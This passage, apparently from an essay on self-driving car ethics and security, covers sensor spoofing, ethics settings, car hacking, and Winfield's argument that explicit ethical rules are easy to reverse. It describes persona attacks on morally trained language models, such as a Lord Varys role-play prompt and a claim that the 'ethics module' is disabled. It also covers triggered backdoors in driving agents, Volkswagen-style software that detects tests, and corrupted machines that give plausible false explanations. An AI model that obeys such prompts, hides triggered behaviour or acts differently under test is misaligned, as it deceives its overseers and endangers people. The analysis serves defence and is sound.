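A car can also check whether its sensor data is consistent over time. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) cites two detectors, from 2021 and 2023, that look for false lidar data in this way. A real van usually comes into view at a distance and gets closer, so one that suddenly appears eight metres ahead is suspicious. But a child who runs out from behind a parked van also appears suddenly, and the car can't wait for several more readings before braking.

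Memory can also help an attacker. Three of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it disappeared, until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. An attack with a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments has only about a 35% chance of hiding the sign throughout. The car needs to detect a false sign only once, so a 10% chance of detection at each of those moments gives the attack about a 65% chance of success overall.

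Newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses, which Sato and colleagues say can block attacks that need to synchronise with the lidar to create false objects. Attacks that hide objects are harder to prevent. Sato and colleagues hid objects even from a lidar that checks its own pulses.

When these checks leave doubt about whether an object is a person, a planner can multiply the harm expected from hitting a person by the probability that the object is one. Suppose hitting a person would kill them half the time, and stopping would delay one passenger by ten seconds. At the US values that Goodall quotes, stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the object is a person exceeds about eight in a billion. A planner that counted delay as the only drawback of stopping would therefore stop for almost anything. But hard braking also endangers people behind, and if it has a one in 100,000 chance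 of killing someone in a following car, the threshold rises to about one in 50,000.

If a car treats every doubtful object as a person, an attacker can stop it with a cardboard figure or a projector, without the risk of standing in front of it. Requiring more certainty before the car treats an object as a person makes it harder to stop this way, but increases the chance that it will hit a real person whom its sensors could not clearly identify.

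Slowing down early makes this choice less severe. At 54 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. At 30 kilometres an hour, it needs about 4 metres. A car that slows while it takes more readings can therefore wait longer before deciding whether to stop, and a false object may delay its passengers by only a few seconds.

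Planners could also require stronger evidence for facts that reduce someone's protection than for facts that increase it. The car would slow down for a possible pedestrian, but it would not blame a cyclist on the basis of an uncertain red light. A sign could make the car stop but could never authorise it to drive towards someone it had detected. That rule would have blocked GPT-4o's left turn towards the people crossing, though it would not help if the attacker had also hidden them from the sensors.

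## Tampering with ethics settings and software

Someone who can change a car's software can make it behave unethically without deceiving its sensors. The car could detect a cyclist and still pass too close because its rules now favour somebody else. Winfield described three ways to corrupt a car's ethics in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). A dishonest manufacturer might build in unethical behaviour for profit. A user or support engineer might choose a bad ethics setting, a stored value that affects whose safety the car favours. The most serious risk, according to Winfield, is that an intruder might rewrite the rules, perhaps for a whole fleet at once.

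### A dishonest manufacturer

Winfield cites Volkswagen as a precedent for tampering by a manufacturer. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. In these tests, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. The software checked for signs of a test, such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the run, and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

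Inspectors missed the cheating because they measured every car under conditions that its maker knew in advance. A stricter limit would not have helped, since the software would have made the cars meet that during tests too. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference between test and road results when they put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

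A maker could cheat on ethics in a similar way. Test tracks have dummies, fixed layouts and a limited list of scenarios, all of which software could learn to recognise. The car could then weigh everyone's risk equally during tests and favour its passengers the rest of the time. Nobody has caught a maker doing this, but Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, expect market pressure to push makers towards cars that favour passengers, because passengers choose which car to buy or hire. EU type-approval rules forbid such favouritism where lives are at stake, which gives a maker a reason to hide it.

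Volkswagen's emissions were so far over the limit that measuring a few cars was enough to reveal the excess. Crash records would expose a biased planner much more slowly, since the selfish and ethical planners in the Munich simulations differed by only about two serious injuries to pedestrians and cyclists in 2,000 scenarios.

Passing distances would be more useful, because every pass provides a measurement. Suppose a car leaves cyclists 10 centimetres less room on the road than on the test track, and its passing distances have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres. Inspectors would need to measure about 140 passes in each place to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would have to choose roads similar to the track, because narrower lanes could also reduce passing distances and lead them to wrongly suspect cheating.

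Winfield thought no technical step could reduce the risk from manufacturers, so he relied on their fear of damaging their reputation if they were caught. He also hoped that standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, would help. But Volkswagen also had a reputation to lose, and for years it sold cars rigged to pass emissions tests. A technical step, measuring emissions on the road, exposed the cheating, and inspectors could use the same approach to check the software that plans a self-driving car's actions.

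### Owners and the ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues propose letting the passenger choose, using a three-position dial in the car called the ethical knob. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside, and in egoistic mode it does the reverse. In impartial mode, it counts everyone equally and minimises the number of deaths.

They argue that people who would refuse to ride in a car programmed to sacrifice them might accept one whose setting they could change, for instance when a child was on board. The knob has no effect when the passenger is not in danger. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one, they think it should hit the one, whatever the setting.

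Because the results of a manoeuvre are uncertain, Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that can be set to any position x between 0 and 1. The passenger's life has weight x, and another person's life has weight 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and chooses the option with the lower result.

Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and driving straight on has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. At x = 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves, which has the lower score. If the pedestrian's chance of death were 70%, driving on would score 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the car would drive on, although an impartial car (x = 0.5) would still swerve.

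At the selfish end of the range, the formula gives disturbing results. The table shows the minimum danger to the passenger at which the car would drive on, even if doing so were certain to kill a pedestrian.

| Knob position | Value of passenger's life relative to pedestrian's | Car drives on if swerving is more likely than this to kill the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Equal | 100%, so never |
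| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 0.95 | 19 times | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 times | 1.0% |

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept the extreme positions, and leave each legal system to set a limit. They expect that insurers would charge more for selfish settings. The EU's ban on putting occupants' lives above those of people outside seems to rule out any position above 0.5 in a fully automated car.

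Winfield would remove the adjustable ethics setting. He worried that an owner or a support engineer could move a robot outside its "ethical envelope", by mistake or on purpose, and wanted the rules hard-coded so that neither could change them.

### The argument for one mandatory setting

Gogoll and Müller gave another reason against personal settings in 2017, arguing that free choice would leave everyone worse off, including selfish people. They treat the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result that is worse for all of them. Bracanović sets out their argument in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* but rejects its conclusion.

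Consider a simple example with invented numbers. Suppose every dilemma involves one person alone in a car and two people outside it, and that anyone is equally likely to be in any of the three positions. If a person's yearly chance of being the occupant in such a dilemma is one in a million, their chance of being outside the car is two in a million. With a moral setting, the car kills the occupant to save the other two, and with a selfish setting, it kills the other two to save the occupant. The table gives one person's yearly risk of death in millionths.

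| | Everyone else chooses moral | Everyone else chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| This person chooses moral | 1 | 3 |
| This person chooses selfish | 0 | 2 |

Whatever other people do, this person is safer with the selfish setting. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 2, double what it would be if they had all chosen the moral setting. Gogoll and Müller expect people who start with a moral setting to realise that others are taking advantage of them and switch. They therefore want the government to impose a single setting on all cars, with the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

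The argument assumes that most people would choose selfishly, which surveys partly support. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) found that people thought cars should sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, even when they imagined their own child on board. But in later surveys by the same researchers, people preferred to ride in cars that protected the passenger.

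Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* and found less selfishness. Only 23.4% of the British participants and 15.6% of the Japanese said they would buy a setting that saves the occupants. The largest group in Britain chose the setting that saves the most lives, and most people in Japan chose the one that saves pedestrians. When participants imagined that a young relative would often be in the car, the share who would save the occupants rose to 57% in Britain and 40.2% in Japan.

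People who care somewhat about strangers could avoid the dilemma without a mandate. In the example above, switching to the selfish setting reduces a person's own risk by one unit and adds two units to other people's. Anyone who values a stranger's life at more than half their own would keep the moral setting. In a representative German survey, Krügel found that people were willing to take some risk to benefit other road users, and suggested that the dilemma may be weaker when the choice is about risk instead of certain death.

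A mandate could also discourage people from buying the cars. Before Takaguchi and colleagues mentioned crash settings, 74% of British participants said they would probably buy a driverless car. Under the most acceptable single setting, which saved the occupants, only 47% said they would. In Japan, the figure fell from 82% to 60% under a setting that saved pedestrians.

Part of the drop may have come from thinking about crashes at all, so the share of people who would buy a car with at least one of the three settings is a better comparison. It was about 77% in Britain and 79% in Japan. If a driverless car caused 90% fewer deaths than the car it replaced, 77% uptake would reduce deaths by 69%, and 47% uptake would reduce them by 42%. The choice of crash setting could hardly make up that difference, because dilemmas are so rare.

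But these were hypothetical purchases by volunteers from online panels, and they are weak evidence about taxis. Passengers already hail Waymo's cars without choosing a setting or knowing the weights.

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. An owner who programs a car to kill other people to save his or her own life uses those people merely as means. A state that imposes a setting does the same to whoever the software sacrifices, and a majority vote would not make this right. Bracanović also objects on utilitarian grounds, comparing the mandate to a "survival lottery" in which doctors kill randomly chosen people for their organs. The lottery might save lives overall, but the fear it caused could outweigh the benefit.

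One proposal is a car with no rules for choosing one life over another. This leaves open how much room the car should give a cyclist, as does braking by default. Krügel argues that automated cars distribute risk in regular traffic whether or not anyone makes the distribution explicit, and that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the question.

A mandate would also need safeguards against tampering by the car owners it applies to. In the table, one selfish owner among moral ones reduces their own risk from 1 to 0. Some owners would probably pay to have their cars altered, as some diesel owners pay workshops to disable emissions controls.

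In a driverless taxi, the company's engineers have access to the settings. Changing one word in the Munich planner's public code switches it between ethical and selfish weights. In a commercial fleet, such a change made by mistake could reach thousands of cars in one software release, as the fault behind Waymo's school-bus incidents did. A company can reduce the risk by having a second engineer approve each change and by making the software reject any setting outside a fixed range.

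### Intrusions into cars and fleets

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while the journalist Andy Greenberg drove it along a highway in St. Louis. According to the consumer organisation Which?, they turned on the fans and loud music, then brought the car to a stop. Greenberg was expecting an attack, but the lorry drivers behind him were not. In an empty car park, they also showed that they could control the steering, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. Its maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to update their software.

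The table shows what more recent attacks achieved. Researchers carried them out to find weaknesses, and none of the reports concerns a driverless taxi or an ethics setting.

| Vehicles | What the access allowed | Steering, brakes or acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 Nissan Leaf | Tracking, surveillance and physical control | Steering |
| A pre-production electric car | Control of safety-critical functions while moving | Driving disrupted completely |
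| Subaru's connected cars | Locking, unlocking, starting and stopping; a year of locations | None reported |
| Connected cars from two unnamed makers | Unlocking, starting the engine, finding the car | Not reached |
| Volkswagen ID.4 | Heating, wipers, sunroof, tracking, recording conversations | None reported |
| Cars with certain dealer-fitted alarms | Unlocking the doors, immobilising the engine | No steering or braking reported |

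Of the attacks on cars already on sale, the Nissan attack went deepest. newmobility.news' *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering* (2025) reports that the Hungarian firm PCAutomotive entered through the entertainment system and moved through the car's internal networks until it had lasting control. WardsAuto's *Hackers expose cyber threats on pre-production BEV* describes a similarly serious result in an unreleased car, which needed a full battery reset before it worked again.

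Other attacks gave less control over each car but reached far more cars. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry explains that a weakness found in November 2024 gave access to every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. Someone who knew only an owner's number plate could have located the car to within five metres.

In early 2026 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah, who had found the Subaru weakness, got into the servers of two more carmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*. They could send commands to cars in the United States, Canada and Australia. El Balad's *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط* adds that they did not gain control of steering, brakes or acceleration. Sözcü's *İki otomobil markasında büyük açık* points out that an owner might not have noticed an intruder, because the owner's app kept working.

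To turn a fleet into weapons, as Winfield feared, an intruder would need access to the driving functions of many cars at once. The Jeep vulnerability came closest, because it allowed remote access to driving functions and affected many vehicles. None of the newer reports describes an intruder controlling the steering of a whole fleet. A robotaxi company's servers might still be an attractive target, since the cars depend on them for maps, updates and remote help.

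Weaknesses in a carmaker's servers can be fixed faster than weaknesses in the cars themselves. The two carmakers fixed their servers within about two hours, and owners did not have to do anything. Volkswagen took 18 months to begin updating hundreds of thousands of cars, according to Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation*. Volkswagen denies that customers were ever at risk, and an attacker would have had to be within Bluetooth range and trick someone into accepting a connection.

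The dealer-fitted alarms may stay vulnerable the longest. UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti-theft systems installed by dealers* estimates at least 2.2 million cars have them. The supplier released a fix on 20 July 2026, but UC San Diego's *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* says owners must install it themselves, and many may never hear of it.

PCA Cyber Security's *Automotive Cybersecurity News Q1 2026* (2026) counted 265 new automotive vulnerabilities that quarter, about twice as many as a year earlier. The firm sells security services to carmakers, and some of the rise may come from more people looking for vulnerabilities.

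### Signatures, separate networks and locked rules

A digital signature lets a car check that nobody has altered an update. The maker uses a secret key to produce a code from the update, and the car checks the code with a matching public key. If someone adds even a single minus sign to the rules, the check fails. Winfield also suggested strong encryption, which would hide the rules from attackers. A signature has the advantage of leaving the rules readable to inspectors.

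Signatures prove only who approved the software, so they cannot protect against manipulation by the maker. Volkswagen's emissions software would have passed a signature check because it came from Volkswagen. An intruder who stole the signing key could also get software past the check, and Winfield expected determined hackers to try.

Makers can also separate the computers that play music and connect to phones from those that steer and brake. A gateway between the two passes only a short list of permitted messages. This separation failed in the Jeep and the Leaf, where researchers reached the steering through the entertainment system. A driverless taxi can't be completely cut off from the outside, but its gateway could let remote staff suggest a route without letting them change a weight.

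Storing the rules in memory that nobody can rewrite would stop owners, support engineers and remote intruders from changing them, but it would also lock in mistakes. Loke (2019), in *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, observes that connected devices with long lives need updates over the internet as people find errors, although the same connection exposes them to attack. If Waymo's rules had been stored this way when it changed its cars' priorities around school buses, mechanics would have had to replace a part in every car.

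A carmaker could instead lock only the limits on the weights. The hardware might reject any weight on a cyclist's risk that was lower than the weight on the passenger's, while software updates could still adjust the weights within that limit. But a locked rule still depends on the risk estimates it receives. If an intruder alters the prediction software so that it halves every cyclist's estimated risk, the planner behaves as if someone had halved the cyclist's weight.

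### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 require

Two UN regulations make some of these protections compulsory in the EU and other places that use UN type approval. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU member states with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, summarises both. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system from a vehicle's development until long after its sale. They must keep reassessing risks, monitor vulnerabilities, plan responses to attacks and manage security among their suppliers.

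Regulation 156 requires carmakers to have a certified system for managing software updates, and authorities must reassess that system at least every three years. Carmakers must protect updates against alteration. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

Neither regulation covers which weights a planner uses, so a maker could comply with both and still deliver a securely signed selfish planner to every car it sells. The United States has no type approval of this kind, so the regulations do not bind Waymo's fleet there.

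The NIS Cooperation Group identified 107 risks and ranked 14 as the most serious. It found that type approval addresses many of the 14 but offers weak protection against suppliers. A government could press a supplier to hide a function in its hardware or software, or to change how an automated driving system behaves. The supplier already has access to the car, so it could bypass many of the required controls and deliver the change in an ordinary update. The group recommends reducing dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for decision-making, communication and control systems, but this is not binding.

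### When the rules fail their check

A car that checks its ethical rules also needs a response for when the check fails. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) and Winfield (2018) both describe a robot that confirms its rules by connecting to a secure server. In the 2016 preprint, a failed check disables the robot, while in the 2018 article it disables only the ethics and the robot keeps operating without them.

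How a car responds to a failed check matters because making a check fail is much easier than making it approve altered rules. An intruder needs something like a stolen key to get a reversed rule accepted, but can cause a failure just by damaging the stored rules or interrupting the connection to the server.

Under the 2016 design, an intruder who causes a failure can stop the car. An attack on the server could stop every car that depends on it, and attackers could use this for extortion or to block a city's roads. The attack could also kill people if "disable" meant cutting a car's power on a motorway.

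Under the 2018 design, the intruder gets a car that still drives but has no ethical rules, and its passengers may not notice. In the shell game, an intruder who only switched off the assistant's ethical layer could have made it let the human walk to the wrong button, but could not have made it sabotage a correct choice by pointing to the wrong button.

The damage an intruder can do by switching off a car's ethical rules depends on how much of the protection comes from those rules. If the main planner already drives carefully around everyone and the ethical layer seldom intervenes, switching off the layer changes little. In the Munich planner, the rules provide far more of the protection. In the simulations, the planner that ignored risk caused about five times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the ethical one. If a failed check made the car switch to ignoring risk, an intruder could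 cause that increase by making the check fail, without writing a new rule.

Accidental failures would probably be more common than attacks. Suppose 4,000 taxis each make 20 trips a day and check their rules before every trip, and one check in 10,000 fails because of a weak signal. Eight cars a day would then refuse to move under the 2016 design, or drive without ethics under the 2018 design.

According to PCA Cyber Security, an attack reported in early 2026 compromised a company that provides cars' online services and left owners unable to unlock or start their cars with the app for up to two weeks. PCA Cyber Security recommends a "degraded mode", which IT Brief UK describes as keeping essential functions working when online services fail.

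The same idea suggests a third response to a failed check, compared here with the other two.

| Response | What an intruder gains | Cost of an accidental failure |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the car | Stopped cars, possibly a whole fleet | Stranded passengers and blocked roads |
| Disable only the ethics | Moving cars without ethical rules | Less protection, which may go unnoticed |
| Use a protected copy of the approved rules, then park | Delays and possibly outdated rules | A slower trip and an inspection |

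With the third response, the car checks the signature itself, so a lost connection doesn't count as a failure. If the working copy of the rules is damaged, the car switches to a protected copy, slows down and parks where it won't block traffic. It stays out of service until staff have inspected it. The car makes an immediate controlled stop only if the protected copy also fails.

An intruder could still use this fallback to bring back an old mistake. In its 2026 recall, for example, Waymo ranked construction zones above other freeway hazards. If the protected copy dated from before that change, an intruder could restore the old ranking by damaging the working copy. Waymo had named that ranking as one possible reason its cars drove into closed lanes. The maker would therefore have to replace the protected copy after every safety fix, through a process that ordinary updates cannot use.

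## Whether explicit ethics makes a car easier to misuse

Signatures and protected copies make a car's ethical rules harder to corrupt, but Winfield doubted that technical measures would stop a determined hacker. He wrote on Robohub in 2018 that people who can build ethical machines would seem to have a moral duty to do so. But he had come to think that this duty might not extend to driverless cars, because an attacker can easily reverse explicit rules.

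### Winfield's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Explicit ethics gathers a car's behaviour into a small number of rules.
2. An attacker can reverse a few rules more easily than a whole driving system.
3. The cars in a connected fleet share the same rules, so one attack can reach all of them.
4. Therefore, cars with explicit ethics are uniquely vulnerable.

Winfield grants that hackers can also attack cars without explicit ethics, but says that turning those cars into weapons is "far more challenging".

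Designs differ in how much of a car's behaviour depends on a few rules. In the shell-game robot, every action depended on a single number. The Munich planner weighs risks only after checking each trajectory for predicted collisions and excessive risk. If an intruder reversed the sign of the weighted sum, the planner would favour riskier trajectories, but only among those that had passed these checks.

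The checks would limit the danger in any one encounter, but the danger could still add up across a fleet. If 4,000 taxis each passed 100 cyclists a day, with a one-in-ten-million chance of a serious injury each time, they would seriously injure about one cyclist every 25 days. If the maximum acceptable risk were one in 100,000, the reversed planner could seriously injure up to four a day. To cause more harm, the intruder would also have to find and remove that limit.

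Ethical rules are easy to reverse, but so are rules that have nothing to do with ethics. Many ordinary planners add up penalties, and one with a large penalty for hitting obstacles would steer towards them if someone reversed that penalty. It would probably hit a kerb or a parked car within seconds. An ethical planner distinguishes people from objects and estimates how badly a crash would hurt each person, so a reversed version could drive round the parked car and head for a pedestrian. This is the best support for Winfield's claim. Still, most self-driving cars already distinguish people from objects, because pedestrians, unlike lamp posts, may step into the road.

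An attack on a fleet could be very serious because the cars share software. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) points out that minor errors can add up to very serious problems when every car from a large manufacturer makes them. But the cars share all their software, including the parts that predict movement and apply the brakes, so the risk is not limited to ethical rules. Waymo's school-bus fault reached thousands of cars through a change to the prediction software, with no known ethical rule involved.

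The premises therefore show that some explicitly ethical cars would be easier to turn into weapons, but not that such cars are uniquely vulnerable. Cave and colleagues say that ethical reasoning may be "especially vulnerable" to corruption, but that avoiding it would not solve the problem and including it might make some machines more resilient. For example, a separate ethical layer could veto dangerous trajectories from a planner that an intruder had corrupted, provided the intruder had not reached the layer as well.

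### Objections and replies

An intruder who can rewrite a car's ethical rules may already be able to command its steering. The researchers who took over the Jeep and the Nissan Leaf did not need an ethical rule to do so. If one break-in gives access to both the rules and the steering, leaving out the rules does not protect anyone.

The best reply is that steering a car remotely takes continuous work, because the attacker needs live video, a fast connection and a driver for each car, and loses control if the connection drops. A car with reversed rules could use its own sensors to seek out people, so one intruder could corrupt thousands of cars and then disconnect. However, an intruder who can install new software could also write a harmful goal for a car that has no ethical rules. That takes more skill than reversing existing rules with a minus sign, but the intruder would only have to do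 it once.

The objection also depends on the rules being as well protected as the steering. If owners or support engineers could edit the ethics settings but not the steering software, explicit ethics would make misuse easier, though the maker could prevent this by locking the settings.

Another objection is that the danger comes from the ability to predict people, which any good driving system needs. The three shell-game robots all made the same predictions. With or without ethical rules, a car has to predict where a cyclist will be in two seconds to avoid the cyclist reliably.

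In Winfield's defence, an ethical planner estimates how bad each outcome would be for people, as well as predicting where they will be. The Munich planner, for example, estimates injuries from speed, mass and angle, and a reversed version would favour the most harmful impact. These estimates would help an attacker only slightly, since it is obvious that a faster impact does more harm. The worry applies more to care robots, which would need to know much more about people than a car does. Vanderelst and Winfield warned in 2016 that ethical robots would eventually need to understand people's weaknesses, desires and emotions, and that unscrupulous manufacturers could exploit this understanding.

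Readable rules also help security, because people can check them, log their use and restore them after an attack. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who build machines that learn ethical principles from examples, make a related point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Their machines can produce the principle behind an action, and people can examine the agreed cases that led to each part of it. A reversed principle would contradict those cases.

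A check like this helps only if someone runs it before the car does harm, using tools the intruder cannot reach. It also needs a trustworthy record of what the rules should be. For its rule language, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* assumes that people have already decided the ethical priorities elsewhere. If an intruder altered both the record and the rules, the reversed rules would pass the check.

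Logs can also mislead. Cave and colleagues warn that a corrupted machine that is good at giving ethical explanations could persuade people to accept serious harm. A car might record a plausible reason for every close pass, so investigators would have to compare its reasons with the sensor recordings. Checks and logs would probably expose an owner who had changed a weight months earlier, but they could be too late to stop an intruder who needed the cars for only an hour.

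### The same attack on three designs

Suppose an intruder breaks into a robotaxi company's update server to make its cars hit pedestrians. The table compares a car with explicit ethical rules, a car with fixed safety limits and no ethical reasoning, and a car that learned its behaviour from data.

| Design | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must change | How the company could notice |
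|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | Where the software stores its weights and risk limits | A sign or a few numbers | Compare the rules with the approved copy; replay test scenes |
| Fixed safety limits | How the car enforces the limits, and how its planner sets goals | Remove the limits and add a harmful goal | Compare the software with the approved copy; test the brakes with a dummy |
| Learned behaviour | How to retrain the network, or what input misleads it | The network or its training data, or only the text it reads | Compare the network with the approved copy, which would miss corrupted training data and misleading text |

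The explicit rules are the easiest to reverse, but the change is also the easiest to find and undo, because an engineer who compared the original and altered versions would see the unapproved minus sign.

If an attacker removed the fixed limits, the car would fail to brake for people in its path. This could kill many people, but the car would not deliberately steer toward them. An attacker who wanted it to do that would have to write the harmful goal, whereas reversing an ethical rule would provide one. The maker could also lock the limits in hardware.

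Learned behaviour has no single moral rule to reverse, so an attacker would usually need more skill or access to the training data. But the attacker's change could be very hard to find. In the backdoor experiments on simulated driving agents, some altered agents drove normally until a trigger appeared. If the company itself trained a network on corrupted data, the network would still carry a valid signature. Ben Byford, one of Poulsen's co-authors, says people mostly cannot examine the intentions behind a machine-learning system, whether or not its designers meant well.

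A car can combine explicit ethical rules with fixed limits. Adam Poulsen describes an automated wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the controls, which is an ethical choice in favour of independence. If the user is about to hit something, the wheelchair locks the controls and takes over again. In a car, ethical rules could likewise decide how much room to give a cyclist and a truck, while a separate system braked for anyone in the car's path. If an attacker reversed the rules, the car would pass dangerously close to others, but the brakes would prevent or soften most deliberate collisions. This protection would fail if the same break-in could alter both systems.

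### Persona attacks on morally trained models

Some evidence about attacks on learned ethics comes from language models. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (September 2026), Singh tested whether moral training protects a model against persona attacks, which are instructions to adopt an unethical character or outlook. One prompt told the model to act as Lord Varys, the scheming adviser in *Game of Thrones*. Another described a fictional economist who had supposedly proved that moral reasoning is a bias, and a third said that the model's ethics module was temporarily disabled.

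Singh trained the models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, a second language model scored the moral reasoning behind each move, and higher scores earned a larger reward. Singh then gave the models 30 short stories with four choices each. In one story, a poor family cannot pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits. Each choice had a score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as harm, deception and selfishness, and a lower score meant a more ethical choice.

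In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, persona attacks raised the average score by 0.162 without moral training and by 0.031 with it. The 95% confidence intervals, about 0.097 to 0.227 and −0.006 to 0.068, do not overlap. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the increase was also larger without moral training, at 0.046 compared with 0.027, but the intervals overlap widely.

A larger experiment used 205 stories and five training runs, and included persona attacks in a quarter of the training episodes. The average rise fell from 0.175 to 0.030. When Singh kept the attacks in training but gave random rewards, the rise was still 0.168, so exposure to the attacks was not enough, and the content of the reward seems to have mattered.

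Although the largest model became harder to corrupt, it also became worse at recognising right and wrong, and its accuracy on a standard test of moral judgement fell from 78% to 66.5%. Role-play also remained a weakness. In the first experiment, the Lord Varys attack raised the trained model's score from 0.032 to 0.125. Adding a safety instruction before the persona reduced this attack's effect by at most 14% in the largest model and usually made things worse in the smaller models.

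Singh also found that one pattern of internal activity could reproduce much of the learned protection. Adding this pattern at one layer of the untrained model cut the average rise from 0.173 to 0.054, though it helped little against role-play. If subtracting the pattern has the opposite effect, an intruder with access to a trained model might weaken its ethics with a small change. Learned ethics may therefore be less widely spread through a network than Winfield's argument suggests.

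The models chose between written options and did not drive a car. The persona attacks also had an advantage over a stranger's roadside sign because they were placed in the model's main instructions, where a sign's text would not normally appear. But the experiments with misleading signs showed that driving models that interpret scenes in words can also follow hostile text. Singh's results suggest that moral training could reduce this weakness without removing it.

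### Whether to build moral machines at all

Even a small added danger is hard to justify if explicit ethics brings no benefit. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) examines six reasons for building machines that reason morally, including preventing harm and winning public trust, and rejects them all. Lawn mowers and lift doors can hurt people, but designers add a guard or a sensor instead of moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want engineers to build safe robots and call them safe, and they propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

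Winfield, another of Poulsen's co-authors, replied that the moratorium was premature because only a few laboratory prototypes existed. If such machines became practical, he would want public consultation first, then stricter testing and oversight than for other robots.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan argue that safety alone cannot settle whose safety comes first. Their main example is a self-driving car that must either hit several people or swerve and hit one. They also doubt that restricting where machines operate would work for cars. Self-driving cars would need roads without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, and people would have to keep using more dangerous human-driven cars everywhere else. They answer nine objections to moral machines, but none is about hacking, so Winfield's argument needs a separate answer.

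Their crash example is also weaker than it looks, because a carmaker could decide the case in advance with a fixed rule to brake in the lane. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, traffic law already covers most of the more common ethical problems in driving, such as speeding and risky overtaking.

Cave and colleagues offer a better test, under which a machine needs ethical reasoning if experts cannot write a complete rule in advance and the possible situations are too varied to list. Factory machines that must shut down whenever a person enters don't meet this test, however complicated the factory is. A car comes closer because it cannot stop whenever a person is near, and a fixed gap of 1.5 metres for cyclists doesn't help when the road is too narrow. Someone then has to decide how to divide the risk, either in advance or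 through rules that the car applies on the spot.

One of the six reasons for building moral machines is that they could prevent their own misuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that right and wrong uses are often hard to tell apart. They imagine a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape domestic violence, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car with ethical reasoning could at least consider her situation, while a car following a fixed rule could not. But a car that accepts reasons for breaking a rule can also be deceived by false ones. Automatic brakes could prevent the most obvious misuse, driving into a crowd, without any moral reasoning.

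In the Munich simulations, the ethical planner protected pedestrians and cyclists much better than the selfish one but hardly reduced total harm. Even a slightly higher risk of attack could outweigh such a small reduction. If ethical rules prevented ten serious injuries a year in a fleet and an attack on those rules would cause 1,000, an increase of more than one percentage point in the yearly chance of such an attack would make the rules do more harm than good. Nobody knows the real figures. The calculation also leaves out fairness, which is the main reason for having such rules.

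The many lives that self-driving cars might save do not settle the matter either. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Etienne, 2020) criticises both the Moral Machine survey and the wider use of ethics to promote these cars. According to Rigley's (2022) summary, which has the same title, Etienne argues that the survey collected quick, uninformed reactions and distracted attention from problems such as terrorist hacking. Etienne also thinks manufacturers have no sound basis for using moral arguments to win favourable regulation, because the money spent on the cars could relieve starvation instead and the cars would still kill some people who would otherwise have lived.

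Rigley finds this second part of the argument less convincing, with good reason. Almost any product uses money that could have fed people. And if fewer people die overall, the average person's risk falls, even though some of those who die would otherwise have lived. But lower crash rates are an argument for automated driving, not for explicit ethics, since Waymo's cars achieved them without any ethical rule that the company has disclosed.

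## Who answers for the car's choices

Even a fleet with a very low crash rate will sometimes hurt someone. Suppose a driverless taxi overtakes a cyclist too closely on a narrow street and clips her handlebar, and she falls and breaks her leg. As in the first overtaking example, the planner chose the narrow pass because it had the lowest total cost. Several people, most of whom have probably never seen the street, influenced that total.

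### The people behind one close pass

Whoever wrote the rule decided that the car should add up everyone's risk and treat delay as a drawback. If they only published a general method, as the Munich researchers did, they had little control over how a taxi company used it. Whoever set the weights contributed more directly to the harm, because a higher weight on the cyclist's risk could have made the car give the cyclist more room.

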